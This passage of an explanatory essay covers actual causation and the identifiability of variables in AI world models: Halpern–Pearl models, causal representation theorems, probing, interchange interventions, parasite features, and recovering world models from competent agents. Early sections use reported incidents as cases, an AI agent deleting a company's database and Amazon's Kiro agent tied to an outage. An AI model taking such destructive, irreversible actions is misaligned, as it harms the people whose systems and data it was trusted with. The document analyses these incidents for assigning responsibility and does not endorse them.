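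But Papineau doesn't claim to have settled which model to use for a particular event. Leaving a quantity out of a model, he says, means treating it as part of a fixed background, and this can change verdicts about actual causation. He acknowledges that philosophers still debate how far the choice depends on anything beyond practical considerations. His account makes it an objective matter whether access permissions affect outages, but it doesn't settle whether someone investigating one outage should treat the permissions as fixed.

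### Assigning responsibility

An investigator who follows Halpern and Pearl should present the model behind a finding that the agent caused the damage, so that others can challenge its variables. This suits a hearing with two sides, but it is less helpful to an insurer who has to decide alone between two good models.

The rules about "some" and "all" work like burdens of proof. Under "some", anyone who wants to blame the agent needs only one apt model in which it is a cause, so the agent's developer would have to show that it isn't a cause in any apt model. Under "all", the developer needs only one apt model in which the agent isn't a cause. An engineer looking for faults to repair has reason to prefer "some", because overlooking a cause may be worse than checking an event that turns out not to matter. A court about to impose a penalty may prefer "all".

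McDonald's view requires investigators to state what they are holding fixed. Suppose again that the Amazon outage needed both Kiro's decision and the loose access controls. If an agent with that access was bound to act as Kiro did, only the controls could have been different, and they were the cause. If only Kiro's decision could have been different, it was the cause. If either could have been different, both were causes. Amazon's statement that the cause was user error and "not AI" is therefore true only on the assumption that Kiro could not have acted otherwise. Amazon would have to defend that assumption, especially if engineers could have configured the agent to ask before deleting anything.

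An investigator using Gallow's theory has to decide what counts as default before tracing any causes. Gallow thinks this suits the practice of blame, in which people trace a bad outcome back to a wrong act and don't much care whether the act did harm directly or by disabling a safeguard. Omissions are harder to judge. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the cloud provider Railway accepted the command without asking for confirmation. If providers are expected to ask, the omission was deviant and can be a productive cause. If not, it counts as a cause only if we also accept plain counterfactual dependence as causation, which Gallow leaves open. Anyone who accepts such dependence as causation also has to count every other omission of an act that would have saved the data, even by people who had no duty to act.

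Papineau points out that many decisions don't require knowing what caused a particular outcome. Someone deciding whether to smoke needs to know how likely smoking is to make the difference between getting cancer and not, averaged over the circumstances they might be in. Similarly, an operator deciding whether to let agents delete files without confirmation can estimate how much that permission raises the risk of losing data without knowing whether the agent or the scheduled job emptied the folder.

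## Whether a learned world model's variables can be identified

In the cases so far, a person chose the variables and could defend the choice. When an agent learns a world model from data, training produces the variables, which may not be the ones people use when they ask about causes.

A household robot's camera might show a vase on a table and a fence through the window. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. An encoder, usually a neural network, compresses them into perhaps a few dozen latent variables. A second network predicts the next values of these variables from their current values and the robot's action. Some world models also train a decoder to rebuild the image from the latent variables. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder and learns by predicting its own representation of a related image, such as the next one. Neither kind of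 training requires the encoder to use one variable for the vase and another for the fence.

### The vase and the storm

Let V be 1 if the vase is whole and W be 1 if the fence is standing. The robot breaks the vase and a storm flattens the fence, so both variables go from 1 to 0. The robot's action is a but-for cause of V = 0. Now suppose the model instead learned the sum and difference of V and W.

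| | V | W | z₁ = V + W | z₂ = V − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| what actually happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| without the robot's action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| without the storm | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The robot's action is not a but-for cause of z₁ being below 2, because the storm alone brings it down to 1. z₁ is below 2 exactly when the robot acts or the storm comes, so the model has the same form as the deleted-files model, L = A ∨ J. The 2005 version of the HP definition counts each event as a cause, while the 2015 version counts only the two together as a cause.

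If the outcome is the exact value z₁ = 0, the robot's action is a but-for cause, but so is the storm, which never touched the vase. The other variable, z₂, is 0 before and after, yet it would have been 1 if the robot had not acted.

The learned variables still contain all the information in V and W, since V = (z₁ + z₂)/2. The robot's action is a but-for cause again if the outcome is stated as z₁ + z₂ = 0, but stating it that way requires knowing the formula for V, which the model does not provide.

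### What identifiability means

The true latent variables z produce an observation x = g(z), from which the encoder computes the variables ẑ. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. This standard is too strict for latent variables, because no data can show what order to list them in or what units to use.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, therefore allow for these two ambiguities. The latent variables are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if every model that fits the data and meets the assumptions satisfies

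ẑᵢ = φᵢ(z_π(i)) for every i,

where π reorders the variables and each φᵢ is a smooth, invertible function of a single variable. The rescaling need not be linear. The learned causal graph must also match the true one after the same reordering. A weaker property, linear identifiability, requires only that ẑ = Mz for some invertible matrix M. The sum and difference of V and W meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

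Permuting and rescaling the variables does not change any verdict of the HP definition. Each setting of the true variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the learned ones, so every intervention and every witness has a counterpart. For example, if the model has learned u = 3 − 2V, then V = 0 becomes u = 3, and the robot's action is a but-for cause of u = 3. One also has to translate thresholds, since "below" can become "above", and apply any normality ordering to the same situations as before. Rescaling does change distances, so breaking the vase moves V by 1 but u by 2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the strength of each causal link stays the same under a measure based on how much cutting the link changes the joint distribution.

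Mixing can change the verdict, as the table shows. It does to V and W roughly what Hall's substituted variable did to his example.

### Why observations alone are not enough

Without further assumptions or information, nonlinear observations generally do not determine the latent variables behind them. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for this basic result.

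Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with Gaussian (bell-curve) variables in *DSReg*. Let v be how far the vase has moved and w how far the fence leans, and suppose they are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(v² + w²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves the density unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces v and w with their sum and difference, apart from scale and sign, and these are also independent and Gaussian.

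If U is the rotation, then g(z) = g(U⁻¹(Uz)). A model whose latent variables are Uz, and whose decoder first undoes the rotation, generates the same images with the same probabilities, so collecting more images can't distinguish it from the original. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) states that without identifiability there is no guarantee that a representation reflects the truth "even with infinite data and computation". The same problem arises for other continuous, independent variables, because one can stretch them until they are Gaussian, rotate them, and undo the stretching.

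The yes-or-no variables in the table are a little easier to identify. If V + W is 2, V − W has to be 0, so a learner that requires independent variables could reject the pair V + W and V − W. The pair would also fail the check that an apt model's variables are distinct. Neither objection applies to continuous quantities, such as positions and angles.

Mixing also makes control harder. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a robot has to slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can shift the knife.

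When the latent variables affect one another, the data rule out even fewer models. Suppose the falling fence shakes the wall and moves the vase. A model could replace the vase's position with a variable for everything else that moves the vase, and have the decoder compute the position from that variable and the fence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such a model can fit equally well, although its graph has no arrows. In that model, the fence's fall can't cause any change in the new variable.

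### Identifying variables from interventions

Interventions help because they change one mechanism and leave the others alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues study a learner with several datasets, each collected after somebody has intervened on one latent variable. The learner isn't told which variable that was. An intervention here replaces a variable's mechanism with a random draw that ignores its usual causes, which they call a perfect intervention. For two latent variables, they prove identifiability up to permutation and rescaling under these assumptions:

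- The observation determines the latent variables, and does so smoothly.
- The datasets share the same observation process and the same mechanisms, except for the one replaced.
- There is one dataset without interventions, and one with a perfect intervention on each variable.
- The probability densities are smooth and positive everywhere, and influences along different paths do not cancel exactly.
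- Each intervention changes the relative frequency of a variable's values everywhere, not just in some range.
- The ordinary mechanisms and the replacements are not finely tuned to each other.

The main step of the proof compares ordinary data with a dataset in which somebody has set the fence's angle w at random. Suppose the fence affects the vase. Only the mechanism for w differs between the two datasets, so the ratio of a state's frequency in the second to its frequency in the first depends only on w and can be written r(w). In a rival model that attributes the intervention to its own variable z₁, the same ratio depends only on z₁ and can be written s(z₁). Both models describe the same images, so s(z₁) = r(w) for every image.

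If z₂ changes while z₁ stays fixed, the left side does not change, so r(w) does not either. By assumption, r always rises or always falls with w, so w stays the same too. The fence's angle therefore depends only on z₁, and z₁ can't be a mixture of fence and vase. A similar argument with the other intervention shows that the vase's position depends only on z₂. The assumption about fine tuning rules out the remaining possibility, that the learner matches the interventions to the wrong variables.

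For more than two variables, the theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know how many latent variables there are and which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but it no longer needs a dataset without interventions.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable case on 50 artificial systems, fitting a separate model for each possible graph and each assignment of interventions. In most cases the correct model predicted new data best. It also approximately recovered the true variables, which the other models did not.

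Requiring perfect interventions is demanding, because making the vase's random movements larger while leaving the fence's influence in place does not rule out the model without arrows. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) recover the causal graph with at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, without assuming that the number of hidden variables is known. In either case, the robot's ordinary recordings would not be enough, because nobody sets fences at random angles while it records.

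### Time and the agent's own actions

Because a recording also shows the order of events, it can separate variables that a collection of single images cannot. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on an earlier theorem of this kind by Lachapelle and colleagues. The latent variables are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if each depends on only a few of the previous variables and actions, and if these dependencies form a suitable pattern.

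Observing how the variables change over time isn't always enough to identify them. If the vase's position v and the fence's position w drift back towards their usual values at the same rate, the next value of v + w depends only on its current value, and the same is true of v − w. The sum and difference then look as simple as the original variables. The robot's actions make it possible to tell the two pairs apart, because pushing the vase changes both the sum and the difference but only one of the original variables.

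In *BISCUIT*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) build a method on this idea. At each step the learner receives an image and a record R of some outside influence, such as the movement of a robot arm. It isn't told which variables R affects. The central assumption is that every causal variable behaves in just two ways, one when something interacts with it and one when nothing does. A hidden switch Iᵢ, which is 0 or 1 depending on R and the previous state, selects between them.

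Suppose one interaction lowers the average of v by 1 and another lowers the average of w by 1. Each variable then has two possible averages, 0 and −1. Their sum has three: 0 with no interaction, −1 with either one, and −2 with both. Their difference also has three, 0, −1 and 1. A switch with two positions can produce only two averages, so the learner has to reject the mixture, even though the noise is Gaussian and looks the same after a rotation.

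With more variables this is not always enough, and the theorem has further conditions. The observation must determine the causal variables, and variables at the same time step must not affect each other directly. Every variable also needs a distinct interaction pattern, meaning that its switch is never a fixed function of another variable's switch. Finally, interactions must have sufficiently varied effects. Lippe and colleagues measure the effect on a variable C by

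Δ(C) = log p(C | I = 1) − log p(C | I = 0),

where both probabilities also depend on the previous state. One way to meet the condition is for Δ to be curved as a function of C. If an interaction merely shifts the average of a Gaussian variable, Δ is a straight line, so this route fails. The other way is for the effect to depend on the previous state, differently for each variable, as when the distance a push moves a vase depends on where it stood. If the conditions hold, every model that fits the data perfectly recovers the causal variables up to permutation and rescaling.

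Identifying K variables may take as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions, if the switches do not depend on the previous state. For the vase and the fence, that is three actions. BISCUIT is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, with the switches built into its predictions. It identified the variables on three datasets inspired by robotics, including a realistic simulated household. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a user can also change the learned variables by hand and generate the resulting images. An investigator could use this to picture the room with the vase intact.

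The robot, however, never touches the fence. If R records only the robot's movements, the fence's switch is always 0. A constant counts as a fixed function of any other switch, so the fence has no distinct interaction pattern and the theorem doesn't apply. Adding a wind sensor's readings to R would solve this, because R may include any known outside influence. The theorem would then apply if the data included moments when nothing happens, moments when the robot pushes the vase, and moments when the storm hits the fence. So the robot needs data about the storm for the theorem to guarantee that it can tell its own effects from the storm's.

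An earlier method, *CITRIS* (2022), requires the learner to know which variable each intervention targeted. Even then, it is guaranteed to recover only the part of a variable that depends on the intervention. If the robot can push a vase but not repaint it, the vase's position may end up in one learned variable and its colour in another.

### Theorems on latent world models

These methods rebuild the images or model their full distribution. JEPAs do neither, and the first identifiability theorem for them dates from May 2026. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study LeJEPA, which pulls the representations of related images together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. They assume independent Gaussian latent variables that change according to

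z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. They prove that the best possible encoder computes ẑ = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The reason is that a linear function of the state has correlation ρ with its next value, while a quadratic one has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. Any bending of the variables therefore makes them harder to predict. Among the worlds they consider, those with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones come with this guarantee.

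Ambiguity up to a rotation means that V and W can be replaced by their sum and difference. This does not harm a planner whose objective depends only on distances, as Klindt and colleagues also prove, but it can change a verdict about a single variable.

Recovery of the true variables also depends on the data and the size of the encoder. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles varied as the theorem assumes, a linear function of the learned variables explained up to 95% of the variance in the true ones. On recordings of an arm pursuing goals, which are the kind useful agents mostly produce, their overall measure of recovery never exceeded 50%. In a world with eight latent variables, encoders with fewer than eight outputs kept about as many variables as they had outputs and recovered the rest poorly. Which variables an encoder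 keeps is an open question.

A but-for test requires knowing what the action did as well as what the state was. Zhang and colleagues add actions in a model where the next state is Mz + Ba plus noise, for state z and action a. They prove that training recovers the state and the effects of actions, up to a common rotation, if the true variables are easier to predict than any nonlinear function of them and the actions vary even when the state is the same.

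Suppose a world model predicts the next state as Mz + Ba, where z is the current state and a is the agent's action. If the agent always responds to a state in the same way, so that a = Kz, the data determine only the combination M + BK. The model can then predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For example, if a robot has always swung its arm when a vase was in the way, its data provide little basis for an inaction baseline. A little random variation in the actions removes the ambiguity in principle, but if that variation has standard deviation σ, the model's error on alternative actions can be 1/σ² times its error on ordinary ones, or 100 times for σ = 0.1.

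In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed resolving the remaining rotation by choosing the one that gives the fewest links between latent variables and the pixels they affect. Suppose the vase's position affects 300 pixels and the fence's angle affects 400 others. These two variables have 700 links in total, while their sum and difference have 1,400, because each affects all 700 pixels. Zheng and colleagues prove that this method recovers each variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and effects on a pixel never cancel exactly. The sets may overlap, and one may contain the other. Two variables that always affect the same pixels, such as the position and tilt of one vase, could remain mixed.

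This step works on any representation that is correct up to a rotation, so it does not require retraining the encoder and should also apply to the variables that Zhang and colleagues recover. Under fairly strong assumptions, a world model can therefore provably learn individual variables without labels or a decoder. But a variable with only two values, such as whether a vase is whole or broken, does not fit the Gaussian assumptions, and the exact results describe the best possible solution with unlimited data.

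These theorems recover only variables that the observations reveal, a further limit that matters especially for actual causation. In the file deletion, the verdict on the job's command depended on JD, which records whether the job deleted anything. The list of remaining files is the same whichever command did the deleting, so no method can recover JD if the agent sees only that list.

### What makes a representation causal

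Identifiability theorems usually assume a set of true latent variables. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald ask what would make one set of variables causal and another not. A causal model predicts the results of interventions, but people perform actions, so they need a rule for which actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues call this rule an interpretation.

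They illustrate the difficulty with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again until the result matches her prediction. By that standard, no experiment could refute her, and any model that fits the data collected without interventions would pass.

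Avoiding this circle has a price. Jørgensen and colleagues list four rules that each sound reasonable:

- An action that produces the result the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates dependencies absent from the causal graph does not count as an intervention.

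They prove that anyone who accepts all four rules must return to Sofia's standard, at least for actions that affect the variables. One way to avoid this is to drop the second rule and count an action as an intervention on a single variable whenever it changes that variable in the right way, whatever else it does.

Under this interpretation, the robot can refute the mixed model of the vase and the fence. The sum and difference of v and w are independent in the ordinary data, so the model predicts that lowering one will not change the other. But pushing the vase changes both. A defender could say that the robot intervened on two variables at once, but that is Sofia's excuse. The theorems about interventions need a similar agreement when they assume that each dataset involves a change to one variable. If the available actions always moved the vase and the fence by equal amounts, in the same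 or opposite directions, each action would change only the sum or only the difference.

Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation relative to an interpretation and a set of interventions. A representation is causal if some causal model of its variables correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of those interventions. Causal representations are not unique under this definition. If every action affects one variable at a time, permuting and rescaling the variables of a causal representation produces another one, and there is no better reason to call one of them the true representation than the other.

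Sometimes even adding variables together helps. In one example, X₃ depends on the sum of X₁ and X₂, and some actions set both at once. Such an action also counts as an intervention on X₁ alone, so the detailed model wrongly predicts that X₂ will vary as usual. A model with only the sum and X₃ avoids this mistake. Similarly, an insurer who pays for total damage might prefer the single variable V + W.

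Identifiability does not guarantee validity either. In another example, B depends on A. One action raises the average of A by 1, which raises the average of B by ½. A second action sets B independently of A. If the observations are a linear mixture of A and B, these two actions are enough to identify the variables up to order and scale. A third action then raises both averages by 1. It changes A just as the first did, so it counts as the same intervention, and the model wrongly predicts that B will rise by only ½. A robot that has learned about vases and fences from separate accidents could make the same mistake about a slammed door that shakes both. Excluding such failures requires assumptions about every action the robot might take, including those absent from its training data.

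The definition can also be satisfied trivially. A representation that always has the value 0 is causal, because its model never makes a false prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore suggest further requirements, such as that a representation discard little information or contain some aspect of the world that people have specified in advance. Without such a requirement, a representation can be causal in their sense and still have no variable that changes when the vase breaks.

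## Testing which variables a trained model uses

An engineer with a trained household robot can rarely show that its training met the conditions of an identifiability theorem, but can look inside the network for something that behaves like V, which is 1 while the vase is whole. Three common methods are to train a second program to read V from the network's internal activations, to change the activations and watch what the robot does, and to swap part of the internal state between two inputs and compare the result with a prediction. With any of these methods, the engineer can wrongly identify a variable that the network doesn't use.

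### Reading a variable with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a variable from a network's activations. To probe for V, the tester records activations in a few thousand scenes, labels each scene by whether the vase is whole, fits a classifier on some of the scenes and scores it on the rest. A high score means the activations carry information about the vase, but the robot may not use that information to make decisions.

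The score may not depend on training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that a linear classifier could read the value of one of 32 yes-or-no inputs from the later activations of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A tester who doesn't compare the trained network with an untrained one could conclude that the network uses a variable that merely passed through it.

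A powerful probe raises a different problem, because it may compute the variable itself. If the activations preserve most of the camera image, a deep network trained on them can learn to recognise broken vases whether or not the robot's own network does. Richens and colleagues remark that this makes it unclear whether a world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. Researchers have proposed checking how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the debate was never resolved.

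A low score is also ambiguous. Suppose the network stores two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the vase is whole exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe can classify more than three quarters of the scenes correctly, even though the two numbers determine V.

### Easy variables take up more room

Testers often begin with the directions in which activations vary most, which favours variables that are easy to compute. Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to report two independent features of its input. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network eventually reported both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share had kept growing even while the network was learning the hard feature.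 When the researchers plotted the two directions of greatest variation, the activations fell into two clusters that matched the easy feature, with little trace of the hard one.

Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, so a network may store intermediate results instead of the feature itself. The gap disappeared only when they taught the network the hard feature first and counted every pattern of that feature's four inputs. They found similar biases in several architectures, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed them.

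In the server example, L, whether the files are gone, is probably easy for a network to represent. JD, whether the job's command deleted anything, is likely to be harder because it depends on both commands. An investigator who looks only at the strongest directions could therefore find L and miss JD, even if the network computes both without error.

### Changing the representation

A probe can show that a network's internal state carries information about a property, but not that the network uses that information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts three criteria for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

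Intervening on the activations tests the second and third criteria. In a scene with an unbroken vase, the tester shifts the activations until the probe reads "broken", then lets the network continue. If the robot steers around a patch of clean floor where the shards would be, the altered activations have affected its behaviour as a mistaken belief that the vase was broken would.

The same shift might also change other information. If broken vases usually leave water on the floor, the direction that the probe found may encode both the breakage and the water, and the robot may be avoiding the water. The tester can also delete the direction and check whether the robot still performs well. But networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so good performance after a deletion is evidence, but not proof, that the network did not use the direction.

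The tester also has to decide beforehand which change to the activations counts as "setting V to 0" and what behaviour should follow. Otherwise any failure can be put down to a badly executed intervention, which is how Sofia protects her model in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*

### Swapping states between inputs

The third procedure tests a hypothesis about the whole computation. Suppose we think a language model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, noting whether to carry a one, and adding the tens digits with the carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. The hypothesis predicts that if we replaced the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second and changed nothing else, the model would answer 81.

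To carry out the swap, the tester runs the network on both inputs and uses an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert each hidden state h into new coordinates φ(h). The tester replaces the coordinates thought to hold the carry in the first run with those from the second, converts back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish that run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer. If the swap gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions of this kind.

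Nobody knows the right φ in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search trains φ to make the swaps come out as predicted. This is uncomfortably close to Sofia's practice of retrying until the result fits. How well the tester can guard against this problem depends on what φ is allowed to be and which inputs the tester holds back from training.

### When any algorithm fits any network

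Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that with no restriction on φ, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

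Roughly, the hidden state identifies the input, so the map φ can compute any variable in the algorithm. Some swaps produce combinations of coordinates that never arise naturally, and φ can translate each of these into a hidden state that gives the required output. φ therefore performs the computation that the tester attributes to the network.

Their experiments suggest that such maps can be learned. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps dropped sharply in the third layer for the two algorithms that compare objects, so the relevant variables seemed to be available only in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps still exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained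 networks with random weights.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. The alignment was less accurate after training than before. The largest model began to succeed at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps did so almost perfectly only once that model was fully trained.

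Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe a dilemma about which maps to allow. A tester who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but allowing any map lets the tester find whatever algorithm they propose.

### Replies to the dilemma

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and keeps the broad notion of implementation. Even a contrived map is useful because an engineer can use it to control the network. But control over known cases isn't yet a good explanation, because we usually want to predict what the system will do with untried inputs. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether the items within each pair are the same should manage a new version with arrows. Likewise, a map based on how the network actually works should extend to new inputs, while a contrived one probably won't.

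One of Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The learned map failed on the test set when the training and test sentences contained different names. They agree that generalisation should play a crucial role, but note that in their other experiments the maps worked on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. New examples are therefore a weak test unless they differ from the training data in some way that matters.

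The reply also says that the contrived maps were strikingly hard to learn. In the matching task, this was true of only one of the three algorithms. That algorithm copies the first object, and it stayed at about 50%. The other two are the ones that people would actually propose.

Another response is to allow only linear maps, as most of this research does. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't safe either. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it's about a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the next verb, which is plural if the number is positive and singular if negative. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both correctly take a singular verb.

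Suppose φ instead rotates the axes by 45 degrees, and a tester swaps the coordinate along the diagonal. Giving the man's sentence the woman's value adds 1 to both numbers, so the state becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb turns plural. Giving the woman's sentence the man's value produces (0, −1.5), which is singular. The tester would seem to have found a variable by which women take plural verbs, although the network makes no such connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

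They found parasites in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, swaps along the learned direction made a subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they found an apparent carry variable for two-digit addition. The Llama result is more worrying because a published benchmark had proposed the carry as a variable the model might really use.

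Two checks showed that the model was not using the supposed carry variable. The first moved hidden states around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. The second check deleted the plane. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%, so the model could evidently add without the supposed carry.

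Researchers disagree about whether such findings discredit a swap. Makelov and colleagues had earlier called a related effect an "interpretability illusion" because it relied on a direction that the network's later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable's direction can partly overlap with ignored ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues base their argument on whether the network connects the two directions in normal operation, but concede that such a connection is hard to define for a deep network.

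### What capable agents must have learned

A different approach is to draw conclusions from an agent's success, without examining its activations. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent adapts well enough to changes in its environment, one can recover a causal model of that environment from the agent.

Suppose an agent bets each evening on whether a server's files will be lost. An investigator switches the scheduled job on, so that the files are lost with an unknown probability p. The investigator then announces that this arrangement will apply only with probability q, and that the files will otherwise be protected. The chance of a loss is now qp, so an optimal agent bets on a loss only when qp is above ½. If its bet changes at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. The investigator then repeats the test with the job switched off and compares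 the two values of p to see whether the job affects the loss.

The theorem generalises this idea. It assumes:

- The investigator knows the agent's utility function and can obtain the agent's policy for every mixture of local interventions, meaning changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables.
- The variables in question have finitely many values and include all their common causes.
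- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by changing the environment.

For almost all such problems, one can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility from the optimal policies. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly off and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt tested this recovery on 1,000 random environments with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

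The bet satisfies the last assumption because it doesn't change the files, but a delete command would violate it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that achieve their goals by changing the world, which are the agents an investigator of side effects cares about.

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues does cover actions that change the environment. Its proof gives the agent a choice of goals. The agent must take action a in state s a total of n times, and its first move commits it to reaching state s′ either at most k times or more than k times. The value of k at which a competent agent changes its choice indicates how likely the transition is. If the agent's success rate on goals with up to n steps is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

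|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When the transition has probability ½, the agent is optimal and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance and allows agents that act partly at random.

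### Why the theorems don't supply human variables

These results recover the environment's behaviour in terms of states the investigator has already chosen. The experiment specified the 20 states in advance and tested only whether the agent's choices revealed how they followed one another, so it could not have shown that an agent had discovered the right variables for itself.

The goals are stated in the investigator's variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* illustrates this with an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. The theorem still holds because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent that chooses well among the goals must have the right probabilities. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent could do without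 those probabilities.

An agent also doesn't need to learn distinctions that its tasks don't test. Richens and Everitt recover only variables that influence the utility, and Nayebi makes the same point about internal states that no goal distinguishes. A robot whose tasks never depend on vases could meet the conditions of both theorems and have nothing that corresponds to V.

Even where a distinction does matter, the theorems show that a procedure can extract the information from the agent's choices, much as a probe extracts it from activations, but not how the network stores it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that the theorems put no restriction on the mapping between the world model and the agent's internal states. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

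Finally, transition probabilities don't determine what caused a particular outcome. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of them doesn't generally settle what would have happened on the same occasion under another action. Suppose the files are lost half the time with the agent's command and half the time without it. They might be lost whenever a hidden coin lands heads, whatever the agent does, so the command never makes a difference. Or they might be lost on heads with the command and on tails without it, so the command always changes the outcome. Both mechanisms have the same transition probabilities, but when a loss follows the command, the command is a but-for cause only under the second mechanism. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because chance plays no part in the outcome.

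### What a tester should report

Before anyone reads a causal verdict off a learned model, the tester should report enough for a critic to tell whether the variables are the network's or the tester's:

- **The variables sought.** The report should list those the tester looked for and didn't find, with the layers and inputs searched. Hard variables need their own tests, because the strongest directions may not show them.
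- **The intervention.** It should say which change to the activations counts as setting each variable, and what result would have counted as failure. The tester should fix both before the test.
- **The map.** It should give the type and size of φ, and the scores of simpler maps.
- **The controls.** The same procedure should be run on an untrained network and on a variable the network has no reason to use, such as one that links gender to plural verbs. High scores there undermine a high score on V.
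- **New cases.** The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in kind, for example with vases of other shapes in other rooms.
- **Normal use.** It should say what happens when the tester deletes the variable, and whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output.
- **Chance.** If the model is probabilistic, it should say what the tester held fixed when comparing the actual outcome with the alternative.

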